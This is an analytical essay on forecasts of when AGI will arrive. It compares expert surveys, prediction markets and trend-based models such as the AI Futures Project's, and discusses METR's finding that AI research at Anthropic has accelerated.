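The second set of answers leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 to include it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. This puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years after the conditional median of 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

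The definition also makes the forecast date later. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, doctors and programmers would still not qualify if it couldn't do one kind of desk job well. It also has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. A system that a lab kept for its own research would not count, although people who fear an intelligence explosion worry most about that case. A government that waited for the panel to agree could act months late.

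The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal before then. The institute asked them to rate how important AI will be in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. In total, they gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity in 2040, but only about a 20% chance that AGI would exist by then.

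### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can enter. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in late 2026 their combined estimate was April 15, 2030. In late October the estimate had been November 8, 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

To count, a single system must meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send it text, images and audio and do their best to expose it. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those companies set in job interviews.

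*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, calls this definition both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other AI, so a system could do most office work and speed up scientific research but fail to build the car. A system could also meet all four conditions and be unable to hold down most remote jobs, because none of the conditions involves long projects or original discoveries.

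The site also hosts an easier version without the robot, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In late October 2026 the crowd's median was September 3, 2027, about three years earlier than for the full version. The crowd also gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive by September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system qualified but had not yet been confirmed, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

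On a third question, about how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, the median forecast was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site's forecast date for a system that could pass a Turing test and build a model car. A superintelligence could surely do both. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, so there may be no single forecaster who holds all these views. The site's medians therefore shouldn't be read together as one forecast.

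A small market on another site, Manifold, copies the criteria of the full question. The market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has shown an expected date in 2036, several years later than Metaculus' median. The traders may be more sceptical, but the gap could also arise because an expected date is an average, and a few bets on the end of the century can make an average years later without moving the median much.

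### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had recently published AI papers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. 80,000 Hours notes that this date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

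The survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for every task. The gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Perhaps respondents thought people would still want humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood. But that wouldn't explain why they gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, four years before they gave it an even chance of being able to do every task. 80,000 Hours suspects that some respondents did not think carefully about the questions. Whatever the reason, the same survey can be cited for either 2047 or 2116 as the forecast of "AI researchers".

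### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project relies more on trends than on surveys. Its members used to forecast the Automated Coder mainly from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A serious weakness of this method is that nobody knows how long a model's time horizon must be before it can replace a company's engineers. In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

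An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. The simplest version of the model follows the uplift minus one, which is the extra work that AI makes possible. It assumes that this extra doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level at which a company could do without human programmers. If the uplift is *U* now and *U*\* at the milestone, and the extra doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is:

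$$T = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 now and will be 20 at the milestone, and that the part of it above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the milestone in May 2028.

None of these inputs is well established. The evaluation organisation METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, but thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 internal survey. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise. The table shows how much the choice matters when the target stays at 20. The doubling time in the last row is illustrative and isn't anyone's estimate.

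| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Growth needed in the extra | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 6.3-fold | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 19-fold | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 95-fold | 6.6 | 53 months | January 2031 |

The target uplift has little effect on the forecast, and the doubling time has much more. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the uplift at the milestone in the median case of the project's full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date. Starting from an uplift of 2, reaching 20 takes 15 months if the amount above 1 doubles every 3.5 months, and 34 months if it doubles every eight months.

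Engineers probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If the true gain has always been half of what they report, the doubling time is unchanged and the milestone comes one doubling later, which is five months on Kokotajlo's numbers. But if their exaggeration has grown with enthusiasm for AI, the true gain has been doubling more slowly than they report, and each future doubling will take longer than the model assumes.

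Anthropic's staff reported in the survey that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, because the model behind the latest figure, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly in deference to other researchers who had the impression that growth had been slower. That last adjustment moves his date by about six months, or by more if the starting uplift is lower.

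Unlike the simple model, the full model accounts for how faster coding speeds up AI research and for the time a lab needs to train a new model with each improvement. The forecasters ran it three times, calibrating it once each to coding uplift, time horizon and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates each time. They found this encouraging, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each run, since anyone with a rough date in mind can lean towards numbers that produce it.

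An Automated Coder would also fall well short of AGI. The company that had one would still need people to choose which experiments to run, and the rest of the economy would still need people for other skilled work, such as law. Any AGI date from this model depends on a further assumption about how much automated coding would speed up everything else.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the same group moved its dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

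In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone do its research than the world's best human researchers without AI. They now expected this milestone sooner than Lifland and Halstead had forecast in August for the Automated Coder, which is easier to reach.

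They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), would exist before 2028. TED-AI is well above the bar for AGI, which requires only matching capable humans.

They reached these dates in several ways:

- A straight-line projection of AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027.
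- A projection from Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI had automated gave late 2027.
- A projection of the uplift that staff report gave mid-2028.
- The existing model, restricted to the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

The last of these deserves the least trust. The model had just failed to predict the speed-up, and the forecasters kept only the small share of its runs in which the speed-up happened. Whatever caused the model's error about 2026 may still affect those runs. The forecasters acknowledge that they published quickly and could not determine why the model had failed.

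Nearly all the projections also rely on evidence from a single company. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check whether 2 is a better estimate than 1.4.

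The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally takes short timelines seriously, thought the report moved people in the right direction but that some overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Like several others, he suspects many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

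### Where the disagreement comes from

The same forecasters give very different dates depending on how the milestone is defined. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Their median year for AGI was 2050, 20 years later. The superforecasters' dates for the same two milestones were 2028 and 2047, a gap of 19 years.

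The gap also reflects a real disagreement about how soon AGI would follow AI that can write software. Kokotajlo would probably accept a date of 2030 or earlier for eight-hour software tasks, but he would not expect AGI to take another 20 years, because he thinks AI that can write software will soon automate AI research and then everything else. The median expert apparently expects the remaining abilities to arrive at closer to the usual pace. Their forecasts would therefore still differ by many years even if everyone agreed on a definition.

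Forecasts also depend somewhat on who is asked. When LEAP asked its experts and superforecasters the same question in the same weeks, their medians were only three years apart. Two earlier forecasts, which both used Metaculus's definition of AGI, differed much more. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, so part of the gap comes from when the question was asked.

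Self-selection probably affects forecasts more than job titles do, and no group of forecasters is both well informed and disinterested. People who forecast AGI on Metaculus tend to find it important already. The heads of AI companies, who in early 2025 were predicting AGI within two to five years, know the most about unreleased models but also have the most to gain from sounding confident.

The date of a forecast also matters, because forecasts have been changing quickly. The Metaculus median fell from 2033 in February 2026 to 2030 by the end of the year. LEAP's survey closed about six months before METR published its report, so the survey's numbers may be out of date. But the survey's age explains only a small part of the gap between the experts and Metaculus. Even if the experts' median had also fallen by three years, it would still be 2047.

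Forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 individuals and groups who have forecast roughly the same thing, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei, then moved them later during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again. They were evidently reacting to the same new models and to each other, so ten forecasters who agree may amount to only two or three independent opinions.

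A change of method can move a forecast by years even when there is little new evidence. When the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier model in December 2025, the forecast date for fully automated coding became three to five years later than before, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements explain part of this shift, but Kokotajlo had also changed his mind about what the milestone requires, a question no measurement could have settled. After seeing how good one new model was, he decided that an AI would need to handle tasks of only one year, instead of three, to replace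 a company's engineers.

Readers of a survey don't see how respondents reached their answers. An expert who answers 2050 may have extrapolated a trend, remembered an earlier survey, or picked a round number. When a forecasting model is wrong, even by years, a critic can find the input responsible.

Forecasts also differ in whether they account for events that could slow AI development. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members had not been clear, even among themselves, about whether their forecasts assumed this. LEAP and Metaculus forecasts cover what will actually happen, including the effects of any regulation, war or financial crash.

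Two forecasters with the same beliefs can publish different AGI timelines if only one of them accounts for possible intervention. Suppose both see a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that companies or governments intervene and delay it past that date. The overall chance by then is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The forecaster who publishes the 60% would have a median before the end of 2028, while the one who publishes the 42% would have a later median.

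A government deciding whether to race China or negotiate a pause with it needs the forecast that assumes no slowdown, because the overall forecast already includes a guess about what that government will do. Officials who see a late date that depends on a pause and conclude that no pause is necessary would be misreading the forecast.

### Patel and Erdil

Two forecasts from November 2026 illustrate how much people who follow the field closely still disagree. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

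Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at school problems to solving some of the most famous open problems. Critics reply that it does so without posing deep questions or inventing new theories. Patel accepts that, but thinks AI research needs those things less, because mathematicians want to understand while an AI lab mostly wants a training method that works. A lab can find one by trying a huge number of combinations of known ideas and measuring the results. He also cites signs that the labs have already begun, including Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

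The comparison is good until checking an answer takes a lot of time and computing power. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is about the likelihood of a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in one. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

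Patel's and Erdil's dates are about ten years apart. Patel's is close to the Metaculus median of 2030, but he expects a far more capable system by then than one that can pass a Turing test and build a model car, as the Metaculus question requires. He is somewhat more cautious than the AI Futures Project, which gives roughly even odds that the system he describes will arrive before 2028. Erdil's date of 2040 is close to the year by which the LEAP experts see a 25% chance, and ten years before their median.

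Erdil's median is the more sceptical one in his debate with Kokotajlo, but he still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The median LEAP expert doesn't reach 20% until around 2039, ten years later, and for a less capable system. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and something over 50% was not very large, and that in either case the world needs a plan it doesn't have.

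In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

The end of 2027 will test these views, but not decisively. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027. Erdil has not published a figure for the same event. If Kokotajlo's view means a 55% chance and Erdil's would be 10%, then Kokotajlo gives a 45% chance that it won't happen and Erdil gives 90%. Someone who started the year thinking the two equally likely to be right should therefore favour Erdil by two to one if 2027 passes without fully automated AI research. That would still leave a one-in-three chance that Kokotajlo had the better forecast.

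## Why the arrival of AGI is hard to predict

Forecasters have had some success predicting AI systems' test scores a year ahead. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, and success with test scores is weaker evidence of that ability than it seems.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people how AI would progress that year. Most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

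| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

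Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The least accurate was for Cybench, partly because some forecasters thought labs would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

The same people predicted AI's effects less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

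### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) is a harder test because it covers several years and includes politics. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, counting from publication, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

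The grade depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories of predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70–90%. They were also grading their own predictions, although they had published them in advance and anyone can check them.

A pace of progress can't describe events that either happen or don't. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and makes compute for them a high priority. Lifland and colleagues count this as a miss, because they would probably have heard if it had happened. Their technology forecasts did better, including one that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. The miss matters more for anyone using the scenario to think about a race, because computing trends are little help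 in predicting what a government will decide.

The scenario's predictions were ahead of actual progress in February but later fell behind on one measure. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research far more than most forecasters had expected, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Forecasts that keep moving

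Many forecasters moved their AGI dates later in 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. Of the forecasters FutureSearch tracks, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025.

Changing a forecast is no fault in itself. But a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to guess the direction of the next change. In symbols, if *P* is the probability of AGI by some date,

$$P_{\text{today}} = \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{tomorrow}}]$$

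A forecaster who expects to give a probability of 60% next month already has a reason to give 60% now. A FutureSearch writer nonetheless admits to having a sense of which way the next revision will go.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a similar experience within a single survey. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked experts what length of software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which meant that most of the progress experts expected by December had already happened.

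### Whether good benchmark forecasts count for anything

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on course for 2030.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it sooner, so those results give no reason to prefer either group's date.

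Forecasters who expect the same benchmark scores can still predict different dates for AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates differ largely because Erdil puts less trust in benchmarks as a sign of progress towards AGI. One reason for distrust is that benchmark tasks can be simpler than real work. Tasks in RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas a researcher at an AI lab works with millions of lines of code. AI had beaten the human baseline on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but the labs still needed their researchers.

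Revenue is the best evidence against this doubt, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them, whatever its test scores. The three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, faster than a group of enthusiasts had predicted, so AI was evidently becoming useful. But a very good programming assistant could bring in that much revenue without being close to AGI.

### What it means to call a date speculative

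Critics often dismiss AGI dates as speculative. The word covers forecasts of very different quality:

- **A guess** is a date with no stated method, so nobody else can find the step that went wrong.
- **A model resting on judgment** calculates a date from stated inputs, some of which are opinions. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles engineers' speed is one of these. A critic can change an input and see what happens to the date.
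- **A calibrated probability** comes from a person or method with a record on similar questions. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen.

Every published forecast of when AGI will arrive is speculative, whether it comes from a survey or a model, because no record of similar cases with known outcomes supports its probabilities. A confident statement that AGI is at least thirty years away is speculative for the same reason.

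Testing whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events. The share that happens will typically differ from 70% by 14 or 15 percentage points, so ten events are too few to distinguish this forecaster from one who should have said 55%. With a hundred events, the typical error falls to about 5 points. AGI will arrive at most once, and no earlier technology is similar enough to provide the other cases needed to test forecasts of its arrival.

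Forecasters can partly get around this problem by dividing the path to AGI into milestones and checking each prediction as its date passes, which is much of the reason for grading *AI 2027*. A forecasting model that had correctly dated automated coding would deserve more trust about automated research, but it would still be untested on the last step. A good record on questions that resolve within a year also doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines over ten years.

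### A trend that bent at Anthropic

Most methods of predicting when AGI will arrive extend a trend, and several trends in AI have already changed pace. METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year.

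Even so, some people had expected more. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting time horizons of eight hours by then. He had seen progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but no very large jump.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, directly tested extrapolation from past progress. The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about half the actual progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating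 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

"Twice as fast" is also less precise than it sounds, because an index of test scores has no natural unit. A ten-point gain near the top of the scale may represent more or less ability than the same gain lower down, and a different scale could make the same models' progress look steadier or more sudden. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One showed no acceleration. It came from a benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

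The cause of Anthropic's speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research. If so, better models should speed up research further. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

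This explanation fits the timing well, and METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It fits 2026 less well, because METR's researchers reached their view after seeing internal data on how much AI was helping.

The two explanations lead to very different dates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI requires ten more years of progress at Anthropic's old pace:

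| What happens to the doubled pace | Wait for AGI |
|---|---|
| It lasts one year, then returns to the old pace | 9 years |
| It continues unchanged | 5 years |
| It doubles again each year | 2½ years |

All three futures look the same during the first year, which is about as much data as METR had.

### A second trend at OpenAI

On November 22 OpenAI published data on a different kind of progress. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

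$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss *L* is better. The model's perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this one number tracks the process from which modern AI gets most of its intelligence.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

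Loss can be a poor guide to progress in AI capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in those years because of gains from later stages of training, so someone watching only loss would have wrongly concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a capability index.

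In 2026 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but two indices of capability did not. On December 5 METR hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

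The break in the loss data may not be the start of a new trend either. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points to reports that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved those problems, it could have applied two years of ordinary research within a few months, using a large stock of unused compute. The break would then reflect a one-time gain from clearing a backlog. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledges having tested on a small amount of text.

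Choosing between these explanations would be easier if other labs published the same measurements. Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but cautions that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

### What could slow progress down

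Until recently, many people who expected a slowdown argued that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against that claim. The figures do count against it, unless Ord is right about the measurement.

A lack of compute, data or money could still slow progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Lifland also suspects that a shortage of good training data will delay AGI somewhat. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. In August, Lifland and his colleagues assumed that this growth would soon fall to between fivefold and sevenfold. That would still be extraordinary for a company of its size, but a lab that plans its chip purchases around tenfold growth would have to cut back.

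Compute is the most disputed of these limits. If AI gives a lab far more research labour but the lab has no more chips for experiments, the extra researchers may spend their time waiting. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's results rule out the strongest version of this claim, because extra labour roughly doubled the speed of its research without a matching acceleration in compute. The results don't rule out a compute shortage that slows research later, which he always considered more plausible.

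Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Even without that acceleration, he thinks full automation would make progress two to three times faster.

Some improvements in training methods also work only at large scale, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Davidson concludes, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, that dependence on such methods would probably slow an intelligence explosion only a little. He asks companies to publish the data that would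 settle the question.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The finding does not cover progress all the way to AGI, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Trend lines are least useful for predicting AGI if it depends on an invention, such as a method for continual learning, which would let a model retain what it learns from day to day. According to Liang Wenfeng's reported remarks, nobody has yet found such a method. If AGI needs one, its date depends partly on when someone finds it, and past test scores give no indication of when that will be.

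But apparent barriers have disappeared quickly before. Models were poor at long chains of reasoning until labs trained them specifically to reason, and then their scores rose faster. A lab can also work around a missing ability, for example by letting a model keep written notes or by training a new version every few months. Whether such substitutes are enough probably depends on the job. An AI system doing research with its predecessor's notes might still speed up AI research a great deal, and it might then find the missing method itself. Neither side has much evidence about how long that would take.

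### Evidence that outsiders can't see

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about the pace of AI. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers.

Anthropic expressed more certainty in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, the company told the public that AI was accelerating this work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

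Unreleased models also make AGI's arrival harder to predict. When METR added models that Anthropic had not released, it became much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support that interpretation.

Some forecasting is possible despite secrecy. METR's findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, because people at the labs had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Outsiders had heard these claims but had no good way to tell them from marketing. A government can demand the documents, but only from companies under its own laws, so Washington could learn much more about Anthropic's pace than about DeepSeek's.

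### An arrival without a date

A forecast needs an event that people can recognise, and the arrival of AGI may not be one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel dates AGI by the year in which most of its members would agree that it exists. This is a sensible way to settle a survey question, but it makes the date depend partly on how quickly experts change their minds, and they already disagree about whether current models qualify.

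Experts can also disagree about whether AI has crossed a narrower threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, the company judged the risk from its July models to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees about the risk but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private report and a great deal of other internal data, so missing information alone does not explain the difference.

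Forecasters can instead predict things that are easier to observe, such as the length of task a model can complete. These predictions are more precise but somewhat less relevant, and even the measures they rely on are getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

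If AGI arrives gradually, uncertainty about its timing may matter less than it seems. A country could respond to each change in its laboratories, offices and armed forces as it happened. The uncertainty would be more dangerous if the abilities first came together inside one company, because people outside it would have no event to respond to.

### The charge of hype

Other critics think the search for a better forecast misunderstands the purpose of AGI dates. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats these dates as tools of persuasion. It distinguishes ordinary hype about a product expected soon, which fades if the product disappoints, from "deep hype", the promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time. Because nobody can check that promise now, it can attract attention and money for years.

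On this account, uncertainty about AGI helps the people who promise it. Nobody knows what AGI is, when it will come or what it will be worth, so company leaders and investors fill the gap with stories that draw on the authority of science. Venture capitalists can profit from these stories before any product exists, and their money makes the stories more believable. Because the promise is vague, a company that falls short can also redefine general intelligence, which it couldn't do if it had promised to make insulin.

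Lab leaders gain from predicting that AGI will come soon, because an early date helps them raise money now, recruit researchers and get politicians to listen. If an executive would say "within five years" whether or not he believed it, the statement is not evidence of when AGI will come.

But the labs also have incentives to understate their progress. A company that admits its AI is speeding up AI research may trigger its own safety rules or invite regulation, and Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than its private one. During 2025, Amodei also moved his forecast to a later date, though an earlier one would have been more useful for raising money. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight than interviews. Pachocki acknowledges, for example, that publishing OpenAI's loss data gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.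 METR's findings about Anthropic also deserve more weight, because they came from people the company did not pay.

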